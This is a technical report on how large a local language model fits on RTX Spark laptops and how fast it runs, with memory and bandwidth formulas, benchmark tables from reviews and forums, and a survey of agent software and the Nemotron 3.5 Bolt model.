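An RTX Spark laptop with 128GB of memory can hold a language model of about 140 billion parameters, stored at four to five bits per weight. A 24GB laptop can hold one of about 27 billion at best. A larger model isn't necessarily slower. On the full chip, a 27-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights for every token can write at most 20 tokens per second, while the limit for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is more than four times the size, is over 100. Simple arithmetic is enough to estimate such limits for an open-weight model.

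### The weights

The size of the weights depends on how many there are and how many bits each one takes:

weights (GB) = parameters (billions) × bits per weight ÷ 8

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. A model with 27 billion parameters takes 54GB at 16 bits per weight and 27GB at eight. A "four-bit" version usually averages somewhat more than four bits per weight, because it includes scaling factors and developers often keep the most sensitive layers at higher precision. At 4.5 bits, the same model takes 27 × 4.5 ÷ 8, or about 15.2GB.

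Some four-bit models average well above 4.5 bits per parameter. *Nemotron 3 Super*, a user's test on Nvidia's developer forum, lists a file of about 78GB for a four-bit version of that Nvidia model, which has 120 billion parameters and so averages 5.2 bits. Denneman (2026), in *Understanding Unified Memory on DGX Spark Running NemoClaw and Nemotron*, downloaded 24GB for the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 30 billion parameters and so averages about 6.4 bits. Download size is a safer guide to how much memory a model needs than the label "four-bit".

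Four-bit storage can preserve nearly all of a model's accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 16-bit version of Nemotron 3 Super scores 83.73 and Nvidia's own four-bit version scores 83.33, according to Nvidia figures quoted in another forum post, *Nemotron-3-Super 120B on GB10*. The post's author ran a different four-bit version and expected it to lose more accuracy because its weights had been rounded after training, whereas Nvidia had trained the model at low precision.

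In the formula, a gigabyte is a billion bytes, but memory makers and Windows use a unit about 7% larger, so the estimates are slightly cautious.

### The context

The intermediate results that a program saves for earlier tokens are known as the key-value cache. In a model's attention layers, which relate each token to the ones before it, every token gets two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The model compares a new token with all the earlier keys to find the relevant ones, then draws on their values. The cache grows by the same amount with every token:

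cache (bytes) = 2 × attention layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The formula includes a 2 because the program saves both a key and a value. A layer makes several sets of comparisons in parallel, called heads. In modern models, many heads share the same keys and values to reduce memory use, so the formula counts only the sets of keys and values that the program has to save.

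*Here's What I Learned About Nemotron 3 Super*, a developer's blog post, works through the sum for Qwen3.5-122B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 12 layers with full attention, two key-value heads, 256 numbers per head and two bytes per number:

2 × 12 × 2 × 256 × 2 = 24,576 bytes per token

A text of 32,768 tokens, about 25,000 words, needs 0.8GB. A million tokens need 24.6GB.

Older designs use much more memory for the cache. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, has 80 attention layers, eight key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, so its cache takes up 327,680 bytes per token. The same 25,000 words take up 10.7GB, and a million tokens would take up 328GB. Two models of similar size can differ more than tenfold in the memory they need for a long document. A program can halve these figures by storing each number in the cache in eight bits instead of 16, but this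 may reduce accuracy.

Some programs reserve memory for the context before they need it. Ollama, a popular program for running local models, reserved space for the full context of 262,144 tokens as soon as Denneman loaded Nemotron 3 Nano. Partly for that reason, the 24GB download took up 27GB in memory. On a machine with less memory, the user can set a shorter context to free some of that space.

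### What Windows allows

Windows limits how much of the shared memory the graphics processor may use. Intel says the limit is half of the system's memory on its recent Core Ultra processors. According to a June 2025 reply on Microsoft's community forum, Windows 11 had no built-in option to raise the limit. With a limit of half, a 128GB laptop would have only 64GB for models.

Microsoft promised a "higher, smarter limit" for RTX Spark in its May announcement but gave no number. According to the early German reviews, the limit is three quarters of the memory on 64GB and 128GB machines. Microsoft described the change as a benefit for "high-memory systems", so the 24GB and 32GB laptops may not get the same share. Three quarters would give them 18GB and 24GB, while the old rule would give them 12GB and 16GB. Under the old rule, a 27-billion-parameter model at 4.5 bits would not fit within the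 24GB laptop's limit.

Users may eventually be able to choose how their PC splits its memory between graphics and everything else. TechSpot reported that a test build of Windows from August 17 contained a hidden feature for controlling the split.

Linux leaves more memory for models than Windows does. *Difference in Total VRAM available for different Sparks*, a thread on Nvidia's forum, describes a DGX Spark with 128GB that shows 121GB of total memory. Its owner had 100GB in use with models running. A model that just fits on Nvidia's Linux desktop may therefore be too large for a Windows laptop with the same memory.

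The table below assumes that the three-quarters limit applies to every laptop. It sets aside a sixth of the graphics processor's share for the context and working memory, and leaves the rest for weights at 4.5 bits each.

| Laptop memory | Graphics processor's share | Room for weights | Largest model | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24GB | 18GB (assumed) | 15GB | about 27 billion parameters | Gemma 3 27B |
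| 32GB | 24GB (assumed) | 20GB | about 36 billion | Muse Glimmer, Qwen 3.6 35B |
| 64GB | 48GB | 40GB | about 71 billion | Llama 3.3 70B; the 24GB download of Nemotron 3 Nano |
| 128GB | 96GB | 80GB | about 142 billion | gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.5-122B, Nemotron 3 Super |

Some of these models barely fit. Llama 3.3 leaves less than 9GB of a 64GB laptop's graphics share free, so a 16-bit cache for the 25,000-word document above would not fit. Muse Glimmer takes almost 17GB at 4.5 bits, which would leave about 1GB of a 24GB laptop's graphics share for everything else the graphics processor has to store.

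A model slightly over the limit can sometimes still run, more slowly, if the main processor handles some of its layers.

### Two models compared

With the cache included, the ceiling on token generation is:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (active weights + cache), with both in GB

The full N1X reads about 300GB per second. For short texts the cache is small enough to ignore.

Take a dense model with 27 billion parameters, meaning one that uses all of them for every token. Google's Gemma 3 27B is an example. At 4.5 bits per weight, it takes up 15.2GB, and the chip has to read all of that for each token:

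300 ÷ 15.2 ≈ 20 tokens per second

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model with about 117 billion parameters. At the same 4.5 bits its weights take up 117 × 4.5 ÷ 8, or about 66GB. Tom's Hardware gives about 60GB, and the larger units that Windows uses would explain most of the difference. For each token, however, the model uses only about five billion parameters, which take up 5 × 4.5 ÷ 8, or 2.8GB:

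300 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 107 tokens per second

The larger model needs more than four times as much memory but can generate text about five times as fast, because the chip reads less than a fifth as much data per token. Tom's Hardware saw this effect on the DGX Spark, where the dense Gemma model seemed to the reviewer to be slowed by its number of active parameters.

Extra memory can disappoint because a large dense model may fit and still run slowly. Llama 3.3 fits on a 64GB laptop, but the chip must read more than 39GB for each token, which limits it to about 7.6 tokens per second. That is tolerable for someone reading along but very slow for an agent that must write thousands of tokens to finish a job. The main reason to buy 128GB is to run large mixture-of-experts models.

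The same division works for other computers. *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Apple Silicon* (Aleinikov, 2026) compares the DGX Spark's memory bandwidth of 273GB per second with Apple's 614GB per second. At Apple's figure, the dense model would run at no more than about 40 tokens per second, twice the limit for an RTX Spark laptop.

### The wait before the first word

Calculation speed usually limits prompt processing. With two calculations per active parameter for each token, the minimum time is:

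seconds ≥ 2 × active parameters × tokens in the prompt ÷ calculations per second

The full chip's realistic peak is about 500 trillion four-bit calculations per second. For a prompt of 32,768 tokens, the dense model needs 2 × 27 billion × 32,768 calculations, or about 1,770 trillion, which take at least 3.5 seconds. Software that calculates in eight bits needs at least seven seconds. For gpt-oss-120b, which has five billion active parameters, the same formula gives 0.7 seconds.

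The second result is too optimistic. Programs process a long prompt in chunks. Each token uses a small part of a mixture-of-experts model, but different tokens use different parts, so the chip probably has to read nearly all of the model's 66GB for each chunk of 2,048 tokens. That takes 0.22 seconds per chunk, so reading the weights alone takes about 3.5 seconds for the prompt's 16 chunks, the same as the dense model's calculations. Larger chunks would reduce this time but use more working memory.

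The large model's advantage in writing therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to reading. An agent can avoid some of the wait by keeping the cache between rounds, so the model processes only the new text.

### More than one token per reading

Both formulas apply to a single conversation. A program can also run several conversations at once, as cloud servers do, using a technique called batching. If an agent splits a job among four sub-agents that share the dense model, the laptop produces four tokens each time it reads the model's 15.2GB, one for each sub-agent. Each sub-agent still writes at no more than 20 tokens per second, but together they can reach almost 80.

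In theory, the chip could calculate fast enough for more than 400 conversations at once with the dense model, but memory would run out long before that because each conversation needs its own cache. Batching helps a mixture-of-experts model less at first, because four conversations will mostly need different parts of the model, and the chip has to read all those parts.

Batching doesn't speed up a single conversation, but speculative decoding can help. If the large model accepts an average of one drafted token per check, each reading of its weights yields two tokens, because the check also produces one. The dense model's ceiling would rise from 20 to almost 40 tokens per second, before accounting for the time spent on drafting. Predictable text, such as computer code, tends to gain more because the small model predicts it correctly more often.

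The gain also depends on the model. In NVIDIA's June figures for a GeForce RTX 5090, this technique and other improvements made Qwen 3.6 27B up to twice as fast, but the 35-billion-parameter version only up to 1.6 times as fast. The larger version probably gains less because it is a mixture-of-experts model, so checking several tokens at once means reading more of its weights than checking one.

### Why real speeds are lower

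The ceiling assumes that the chip reads useful weights at top speed without pausing, and real programs can fall well short of it. Nemotron 3 Super, for example, uses 12 billion parameters per token, or about 7.8GB at an average of 5.2 bits each. A DGX Spark has a memory bandwidth of 273GB per second, so the ceiling is 35 tokens per second. The forum test that used the 78GB file recorded 14.2 tokens per second in its first run, with one conversation and no speculative decoding. *Nemotron-3-Super 120B on GB10* reports an average of 16.99 with another four-bit version. Both results are between 40% and 50% of the ceiling.

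RTX Spark should behave much the same, since Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* calls the laptop's chip the GB10.

The gap has several causes. Memory chips pause regularly to refresh their contents, and Windows, the screen and other programs use some of the bandwidth. The 7.8GB estimate is also probably too low, because developers often choose higher precision for the layers that every token uses. The graphics processor also waits briefly for instructions between steps, and these waits add up when a model has many layers that each need little calculation.

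Some of the gap is due to immature software. The first forum tester had heard predictions that better code would raise the speed to more than 30 tokens per second, close to the ceiling. In June NVIDIA reported a 2.6-fold speed-up for Qwen 3.6 35B over an earlier four-bit version on the same DGX Spark hardware. The gain came from a new version of the weights and better code, including support for speculative decoding.

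Microsoft says Windows now makes larger memory pages available on machines with unified memory. Pages are the blocks in which an operating system hands out memory, and the chip has to look up where each one is. Larger pages mean fewer lookups when a program reads many gigabytes in a row. Microsoft gives no figure for the gain.

### 120 billion parameters and a million tokens

Nvidia says that RTX Spark can run models of 120 billion parameters "with 1 million tokens context", or about 760,000 words. Nvidia didn't name a model in the announcement, but the best match is its own Nemotron 3 Super. Nvidia has called it "optimal" for agents on the DGX Spark, and Nvidia's *Deploy Nemotron 3 model family (Nemotron-3-Nano or Nemotron-3-Super) on DGX Spark* explains how to run the four-bit version there.

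The claim could be true because most of the model's layers are Mamba layers, which condense earlier text into a fixed-size summary instead of saving keys and values for every token. Only the few attention layers add to the cache. *Here's What I Learned About Nemotron 3 Super* estimates that the cache is about a third the size of Qwen3.5-122B's, so a million tokens should take roughly 8GB.

In the first forum test, the model used about 84GB in total with a context of 16,384 tokens, which needs very little cache. Adding an 8GB cache brings the total to 92GB, just under the 96GB that Windows allows on a 128GB machine. The blog post's version of the model is larger, at 87GB, or 95GB with the cache. That doesn't include working memory, so it might not fit without an eight-bit cache.

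Qwen3.5-122B could also just about fit. At 4.5 bits per parameter, its weights take up 69GB, and the cache brings the total to 93GB, again not counting working memory.

A model also has to be able to use such a long text. *Open-Source Speed Demon*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares three models on RULER, a long-context test that Nvidia developed. With a million tokens of input, Nemotron 3 Super scored 91.75%, Qwen3.5-122B 91.33% and gpt-oss-120b only 22.30%. So the claim holds for some models of this size but not for gpt-oss-120b, one of the best known. Qwen3.5-122B was the most capable of the three in general, scoring 42 on an index that averages ten other tests, compared with 36 for Nemotron 3 Super and 33 for gpt-oss-120b.

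Speed is the weaker part of the claim. By the formula for prompt processing, Nemotron 3 Super needs at least 48 seconds to process a million tokens. If it processes them in chunks of 2,048, rereading the weights for each chunk would take more than two minutes. Neither figure includes the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which quadruple when the text doubles in length and become a large part of the work at this length.

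Writing slows down too, because the chip must read the cache as well as the active weights for every new token. With a short text, the ceiling on the full N1X is 300 ÷ 7.8, or about 38 tokens per second. With a million tokens in the cache, the chip reads about 16GB per token and the ceiling drops to 19. If a laptop reached 40% to 50% of the ceiling, as the DGX Sparks did in the forum tests, it would write eight or nine tokens per second at that length.

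## How fast do local models run in independent tests?

A laptop with the full RTX Spark chip should generate about 11 to 13 tokens per second with a dense model of 27 billion parameters, and roughly 40 to 60 with gpt-oss-120b. These are estimates from tests of desktops, some with the same N1X chip and others with the closely related GB10. Laptop reviewers rate local AI as one of the platform's main strengths, but most tested expensive versions.

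### The launch reviews

Many of the first reviews appeared on October 15, the day before the laptops went on sale. Tom's Hardware found that the platform "impresses in local AI" but was less impressed by its gaming. Chiappetta called its AI performance "class-leading". Killian called the HP OmniBook Ultra 16's AI performance "outstanding" but doubted that the price made sense for other uses. In TechRadar's *After more than a week of living and breathing Nvidia’s RTX Spark*, the reviewer was impressed by how much AI, creative and gaming power the chip fits into a small space. The headline of Tom's Guide's *I’ve been living with Nvidia’s RTX Spark for a week* calls the chip "wildly powerful" but "not a MacBook Pro killer".

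The conditions favoured Nvidia. TechRadar's reviewer attended an event the company held in San Francisco earlier that month. Tom's Hardware flew there for a briefing and returned with a Surface Laptop Ultra "in top-end trim". Windows Central's *Absolutely everything I learned while testing RTX Spark for a week* also used a Surface in the top configuration, which buyers of the entry-level version won't have. Schilling tested a Surface too, in *Von Gaming bis Agentic AI*.

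An embargo also restricted the early reviews. On October 15, Windows Central could publish the chip's benchmark results but not battery life, heat or anything else specific to the laptop, so readers could not yet tell how well the laptop maintains its speed on a long job.

Other reviewers used different machines. Timm tested an ASUS ProArt P16, as did גינזבורג (2026) in *אפל צריכה להתחיל לדאוג?* ("Should Apple Start Worrying?"), a review on the Israeli news site ynet. The ynet machine had 64GB of memory and the test lasted several weeks, so it was closer to ordinary ownership than a launch-week trial. These reviews still cover only a few laptop models, while Notebookinfo's *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X 20-Core CPU Prozessor* lists ten with the 20-core chip alone.

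Tests that specify the model, the software and the speed are the most useful for judging how long an answer will take, which a buyer can't tell from a word like "outstanding".

### A dense model on the same chip

StorageReview ran Qwen3.8 27B, a dense model from Alibaba, on two RTX Spark desktops. With one request at a time, the ASUS ProArt GR1X generated 13.1 tokens per second and the MSI EdgeMesa N generated 13.0, according to Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026). Both ran llama.cpp on Windows. The model used the Q4_K_M format, which stores most weights in four bits and some in more, for an average of about 4.85 bits per weight.

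At that average, the weights take up 27 × 4.85 ÷ 8, or about 16.4GB. The chip reads about 300GB per second, so the ceiling is 18.3 tokens per second. The ASUS reached 72% of that, well above the 40% to 50% in the forum tests of Nemotron 3 Super on the DGX Spark. The chip can read a dense model's weights in large blocks, so it loses less time between steps.

StorageReview also tested a Dell desktop with the GB10, which generated 11.0 tokens per second. The RTX Spark desktops were about 19% faster, although their memory bandwidth is only about 10% higher. Differences in test conditions may explain the rest of the gap. The Dell ran Linux and processed prompts of 8,192 tokens, while the reviews of the Windows machines don't give prompt lengths. Shorter prompts would have given those machines a smaller cache to read.

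If the desktop version's full 15% advantage over laptops applied here, a laptop would generate about 11.4 tokens per second (13.1 ÷ 1.15). The drop should be smaller because the power limit mostly affects calculation speed, though it could be larger on a laptop set to 45 watts.

### Larger models and the choice of software

The DGX Spark has been on sale for a year longer, so there are results for many more models. The table's DGX Spark figures for llama.cpp and TensorRT-LLM (Nvidia's own program for running models) come from Nvidia, which used prompts of 2,048 tokens and replies of 128. The others come from Ollama's *NVIDIA DGX Spark performance*, which averaged ten runs in which the model summarised the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* in at most 500 tokens. Both companies have an interest in the results, but they state their methods, and anyone with the machine can repeat the tests.

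| Machine | Model | Software | Prompt processing (tokens per second) | Token generation (tokens per second) | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASUS ProArt GR1X (RTX Spark) | Qwen3.8 27B | llama.cpp | not given | 13.1 | 72% |
| MSI EdgeMesa N (RTX Spark) | Qwen3.8 27B | llama.cpp | not given | 13.0 | 71% |
| Dell Pro Precision (GB10) | Qwen3.8 27B | llama.cpp | not given | 11.0 | 66% |
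| DGX Spark | Qwen3 14B | TensorRT-LLM | 5,929 | 22.7 | 66% |
| DGX Spark | Gemma 3 12B | Ollama | 1,894 | 24.3 | 65% |
| DGX Spark | Llama 3.1 8B | TensorRT-LLM | 10,257 | 38.7 | 64% |
| DGX Spark | gpt-oss-20b | llama.cpp | 3,670 | 82.7 | 61% |
| DGX Spark | gpt-oss-20b | Ollama | 3,224 | 58.3 | 43% |
| DGX Spark | gpt-oss-120b | llama.cpp | 1,725 | 55.4 | 57% |
| DGX Spark | gpt-oss-120b | Ollama | 1,169 | 41.1 | 42% |

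All the models are in four-bit formats. The last column is the measured speed divided by the memory-bandwidth ceiling, which is calculated assuming 4.85 bits per weight for Gemma and Qwen3.8 and 4.5 for the others.

The four dense models tested on GB10 machines all reached about two thirds of their speed ceilings, even though they range from 8 to 27 billion parameters and ran on three different programs. That ratio is useful for estimating the speed of untested models. Llama 3.3, which has a ceiling of 7.6 tokens per second on an RTX Spark laptop, should run at about five.

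The two gpt-oss models are mixture-of-experts models, and their results vary more. On the same kind of machine, gpt-oss-120b generated text 35% faster with llama.cpp than with Ollama. LMSYS's *Optimizing GPT-OSS on NVIDIA DGX Spark* (2025) reports about 70 tokens per second for the smaller gpt-oss-20b with a third program, SGLang, which is between the speeds with llama.cpp and Ollama. The tests used different prompts and reply lengths, which may explain part of the gap. But the chip reads these models' active weights in about a hundredth of a second, so the waits between steps take up a larger share of the time.

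If the speed of gpt-oss-120b scales with bandwidth, a 128GB laptop would generate 45 to 61 tokens per second. It could be slower if software delays limit its speed instead.

LMSYS (2025) concluded that models as large as gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.1 70B run on the DGX Spark but are "best suited for prototyping and experimentation rather than production". Production usually means serving many users, which is more demanding than serving a laptop's one owner. LMSYS groups the two models together, but for a single user, gpt-oss-120b generates text about ten times as fast as Llama 3.1 70B can.

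### Against Macs, AMD and graphics cards

According to Windows Central, Nvidia wants to compete directly with the MacBook Pro and win over the AI developers who moved to it. Apple's best chips should generate tokens faster than Nvidia's because they have faster memory.

StorageReview's results include Corsair's FlexPrime V20C, a $3,999.99 desktop whose Intel graphics card reads 608GB per second, almost the same as the 614GB per second Aleinikov gives for Apple. It wrote 19.8 tokens per second with Qwen3.8 27B, about 50% more than the RTX Spark desktops, though it had twice their bandwidth. It reached only 53% of its ceiling, perhaps because fewer developers have tuned AI software for Intel's graphics cards.

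The next table uses the two-thirds rule to estimate the same model's speed on several kinds of laptop. The Intel result suggests that the rule may overestimate speeds on hardware from other companies.

| Laptop hardware | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Ceiling (tokens per second) | Estimated speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 ("Strix Halo") | 256 | 16 | 10 |
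| RTX Spark, full version | about 300 | 18 | 12 |
| Apple chip with 614GB per second | 614 | 37 | 25 |
| GeForce RTX 5090, laptop version with 24GB | 896 | 55 | 36 |
| GeForce RTX 5070, laptop version with 8 or 12GB | 384 | model doesn't fit | – |

AMD's Strix Halo is the closest rival to RTX Spark in design. It also connects a processor and a graphics processor to as much as 128GB of shared memory, and its memory bandwidth is about 15% lower. Any large lead for RTX Spark would therefore have to come from prompt processing or better software.

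A laptop with a separate high-end graphics card is faster than RTX Spark as long as the model fits in the card's memory. NVIDIA advertises up to 256 tokens per second for the gpt-oss models on the desktop RTX 5090. That card has 32GB of memory, so the figure must be for gpt-oss-20b, which the DGX Spark runs at 83 tokens per second at best. The laptop RTX 5090 has half the desktop card's memory bandwidth but should still be comfortably faster than RTX Spark.

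The order reverses with gpt-oss-120b. *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* (2025), a comparison on a personal blog, gives 41 tokens per second for the DGX Spark and 12.45 for a PC with an RTX 4080. The card has 16GB of memory, so Ollama left 78% of the work to the main processor. The gap was much smaller in prompt processing, where the PC reached 969 tokens per second and the DGX Spark 1,159, probably because Ollama can send weights to the card once for a whole batch of prompt tokens.

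In the same comparison, a Mac Studio, Apple's compact desktop, started at 34 tokens per second with gpt-oss-120b and dropped to 6 in one test as the context grew. Some slowdown is normal as the cache grows, but this drop is unusually steep. Only half of the model's 36 layers store keys and values for the whole text, so even at the model's limit of about 131,000 tokens, the cache takes up less than 5GB. That should cut the speed to a little over a third of its starting value. A shortage of memory or a weakness in the software probably caused the rest of the slowdown, so the result is poor evidence about Macs in general.

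### How fast the chip reads a prompt

RTX Spark's calculation speed should help with prompt processing. NVIDIA's figure of 10,257 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B on the DGX Spark implies about 164 trillion calculations per second (2 × 8 billion parameters × 10,257). Qwen3 14B gives nearly the same result. The DGX Spark therefore achieved about a third of its realistic peak of 500 trillion, and a sixth of the advertised petaflop.

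Both of those models were in NVFP4, Nvidia's four-bit format, which the Tensor Cores can use directly. Gemma 3 12B was in Q4_K_M, and the same calculation gives only 45 trillion for it. Although Gemma is the smaller model, the machine processed its prompt less than a third as fast as Qwen3 14B's. The most likely reason is that the software converted Gemma's weights to numbers with more bits before multiplying. Someone choosing a model for long documents should look for an NVFP4 version and a program that calculates in that format.

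With gpt-oss-120b, the machine performed only about 17 trillion useful calculations per second. Memory bandwidth partly explains this, since reading the model's 66GB takes 0.24 of the 1.2 seconds spent processing the 2,048-token prompt. Much of the remaining time is probably spent sorting tokens among the model's many small sections, each of which has too little work to keep the Tensor Cores busy.

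A text of 32,768 tokens would take 19 seconds to process at NVIDIA's measured speed and 28 seconds at Ollama's, against a theoretical minimum of about 3.5 seconds. Speed tends to fall as texts get longer, so the real wait would be somewhat longer. JetsonHacks' *llama.cpp on NVIDIA DGX Spark* (2025) therefore tests both phases at several context depths, which is better practice than quoting one speed for a short prompt.

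### What speed is comfortable?

Adults read about 240 words per minute, or a little over five tokens per second. A dense 27-billion-parameter model running at 12 or 13 tokens per second writes more than twice that fast, which is comfortable for ordinary conversation. A 500-word answer takes about 50 seconds. Llama 3.3's five tokens per second is about the slowest speed a reader could follow without getting impatient.

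Many recent models, including gpt-oss, write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user may never read it. If the reasoning takes 2,000 tokens, the user waits over two and a half minutes for the answer to begin at 13 tokens per second, but only 36 seconds at 55. Reading speed is therefore the wrong standard for such models, and the larger but faster gpt-oss-120b is much more pleasant to use.

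Agents require even more speed. For example, a coding agent might start with 30,000 tokens of instructions and source code, then work through 20 rounds. The model writes 500 tokens in each round, and the tools add 2,000 tokens of results between rounds. In total, the job involves 68,000 tokens of new input and 10,000 of output.

gpt-oss-120b would take an estimated six minutes for the whole job. At NVIDIA's speeds, it would read the input in about 40 seconds and write the output in three minutes, but the context grows to about 80,000 tokens, and reading the cache would roughly halve the writing speed by the end. Qwen3.8 27B would need almost 13 minutes for the writing alone, even at full speed throughout.

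This assumes that the program keeps the cache between rounds. If it processed the whole conversation again each time, the input would total more than a million tokens, and prompt processing would take at least ten minutes instead of 40 seconds. When an agent seems unreasonably slow on one of these machines, a lost cache is a likely cause.

Splitting a job among sub-agents saves less time than the combined speed suggests. With eight requests at once, the ASUS desktop produced 40.0 tokens per second in total, according to Voltgrid News. That is three times its speed with one request, but only five tokens per second for each request. An agent could finish the example's 10,000 tokens in just over four minutes if the work divided into eight independent parts, but programming work rarely does.

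The Corsair machine lost its lead in this test of eight simultaneous requests, generating a total of 35.4 tokens per second. Calculation speed and software matter more when requests run at the same time, which favors Nvidia's hardware. RTX Spark is therefore better suited to running several agents at once than one would expect from its single-user speed.

A coding agent relies on the main processor as well as the graphics processor, because it also compiles programs and runs tests. In Tom's Guide's *I'm benchmarking Nvidia RTX Spark LIVE*, the 20-core chip scored 2,604 on the single-core part of Geekbench 7, a general processor test, and 23,610 with all cores. Apple's M5 Pro scored 3,690 and 29,659, which is 42% and 26% higher. Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme scored 23% higher than the RTX Spark chip on one core and matched it with all cores. Chiappetta also lists low single-core scores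 as a weakness. A Mac may therefore finish some coding jobs sooner, even when RTX Spark processes the prompt faster.

### Newer software and cheaper laptops

Launch-week results can quickly become outdated. *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra*, Stegmüller's report on a pre-production Surface, found a promising graphics processor but unfinished drivers and CUDA software less than three months before the laptops went on sale. Similarly, LMSYS warned in October 2025 that its DGX Spark results might soon be out of date, and NVIDIA has since published charts of the speed-ups from software updates. Owners of RTX Spark laptops can expect some improvement too, mainly in prompt processing and with mixture-of-experts models. Dense models already run at about 70% of their ceiling, so software updates can't make them much faster without speculative decoding.

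The cheaper 18-core laptops received less attention. They have 17% fewer graphics cores, so they should process prompts about 17% more slowly. Their memory bandwidth is unconfirmed. If it is close to the DGX Spark's, a 24GB laptop would generate about 11 tokens per second with Qwen3.8 27B, as long as Windows leaves enough memory for the model.

The gpt-oss-20b model is a better choice for these laptops. Its weights take up only about 12GB, and it uses about 3.6 billion parameters per token. The DGX Spark ran it at 58 to 83 tokens per second, so an entry-level laptop could respond several times faster with this model than a $5,900 one does with Qwen3.8 27B, though the answers would often be worse.

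## What software runs AI agents on these machines?

An agent on an RTX Spark laptop needs the agent program, a language model, and a program that runs the model. Free versions of all three were available when the laptops went on sale on October 16. Several of the tools Nvidia advertises with the laptops came out later, and a few had still not been released.

| Software | What it does | When it became available |
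|---|---|---|
| Guided setup | Installs any of six agents without typed commands | At launch |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B | Language model for agents | October 15 |
| PAIR | Lets computers at home share the work of running models | Experimental on Windows on Arm in September; supported in version 1.0.0 |
| Switchyard | Chooses a local or cloud model for each request | August 11 for developers; October 28 in Hermes Agent |
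| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B | Small language model for assistants | October 23 |
| Graphics-sharing control | Favours either the user's program or a background agent | October 28 |
| LFM3 | Family of small models | October 28 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe | Speech model | October 28 at full size; smaller versions promised |
| Holo Desktop | Agent that operates the mouse and keyboard | Promised in June |

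### Setting up an agent

In the launch announcement that Gibson carried, Nvidia named six agents that buyers can set up without a command line: GitHub Copilot, Hermes, OpenClaw, Perplexity, Pi and WorkBuddy. Copilot and Pi are mainly for writing code. WorkBuddy, from the Chinese company Tencent, is for office work, and Perplexity is best known for its AI search engine. Hermes and OpenClaw are general-purpose agents.

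In June, Nvidia announced Windows apps for Hermes and OpenClaw. In September, it said that simpler setup of local models was coming to both, as well as to Perplexity's Portable Computer. The older method takes more work. The user installs Hermes as a program that runs in a text terminal and then connects it to a model, according to an Nvidia developer guide (2026).

So far, the claim that setup is now easy comes from Nvidia itself. The speed tests in the launch reviews don't measure how long a newcomer needs to get an agent working or how often the installer fails.

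GitHub Copilot normally uses models in the cloud, so a user who wants to keep their code on an RTX Spark laptop has to choose a local model.

Hermes remembers earlier sessions, runs tasks on a schedule and saves procedures that worked so it can reuse them. It can also take instructions through Telegram, Discord or Slack, so the owner of a 64GB laptop could message it from a phone to have the laptop at home clean up background noise in 20 recorded interviews.

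### Nemotron 3.5 Bolt

Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB the day before the laptops went on sale, and describes it as optimised for tool calling and tasks with several steps. The model has 74 billion parameters and uses nine billion of them for each token. It accepts text, images and video, and has a context window of about 131,000 tokens.

The "24GB" in the name is a target for the memory the model needs while running. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt on One RTX 3090* (Bartlett, 2026) quotes Nvidia's model card, which gives the target as "a deployment footprint below 24 GB" with one conversation and a full context. At four and a half bits per weight, 74 billion parameters would take up almost 42GB, so Nvidia had to use far fewer bits per weight than the usual four-bit formats.

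Nvidia made Bolt by shrinking Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active (NVIDIA, 2026). It first removed parts of the model, leaving 74 billion parameters. It then stored most of the expert weights, which only some tokens use, at about 2.06 bits each, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Bolt*, a guide from Unsloth, which makes software for running and training open models.

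The format rounds weights in groups of eight, because rounding each one separately to two bits would allow only four values, which is very coarse. For each group, eight bits select one of 256 stored sets of eight sizes, and seven more record which weights are negative (the eighth sign follows from the other seven). Those 15 bits plus scaling factors average 2.06 bits per weight. The stored sets can't match every group exactly, so the format still reduces accuracy.

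Nvidia kept other parts of the model at higher precision, including four bits for the Mamba layers and eight for the layer that produces the final probabilities. The whole file is 23.6GB, or about 2.6 bits per parameter on average. Bartlett gives 22.02GB, which is the same size in the larger units that Windows uses.

The context adds little to this. Bartlett found that only eight of the model's 88 layers save keys and values for earlier tokens:

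2 × 8 layers × 2 key-value heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 8,192 bytes per token

A full context therefore needs about 1GB, which matches what Bartlett measured on a GeForce RTX 3090, a 2020 graphics card with 24GB of its own memory. Memory use on the card peaked at 21.7GB with a full context, so the model met Nvidia's target.

Bolt may still not run on a 24GB RTX Spark laptop. About 2GB of the file stayed in the test PC's main memory, but a laptop with unified memory has to hold that part in the same pool as the rest. The total is almost 24GB before counting the memory Windows needs. Unsloth recommends about 32GB for short contexts and 48GB to 64GB for more room. A 32GB laptop would have about 8GB left for everything else, but only if Windows lets the graphics processor use three quarters of the memory. Early reviews confirmed that share only for larger machines. Nvidia promises Bolt for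 "supported RTX Spark configurations".

Unsloth also offers a "1-bit" version that compresses some of the experts further, but its 20.7GB file is still too large for the memory a 24GB laptop would likely allot to graphics.

Bartlett's RTX 3090 wrote about 90 tokens per second. The card reads 936GB per second, roughly three times as much as the full N1X, so a laptop would write about 29 tokens per second if speed depended on bandwidth alone. The laptop could do somewhat better, because the card ran far below the speed its bandwidth allows, so other delays must have slowed it. The small draft model that Unsloth's software uses by default for speculative decoding needs another 1GB to 2GB of memory.

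The card stayed fast in long conversations, generating 82 tokens per second with about 100,000 tokens already in the cache. Storing the cache in eight bits instead of 16 reduced that to 61 and saved less than half a gigabyte, so 16 bits is the better choice on any machine with a little memory to spare. Bartlett ran each long-context test only once, but the difference in speed is large.

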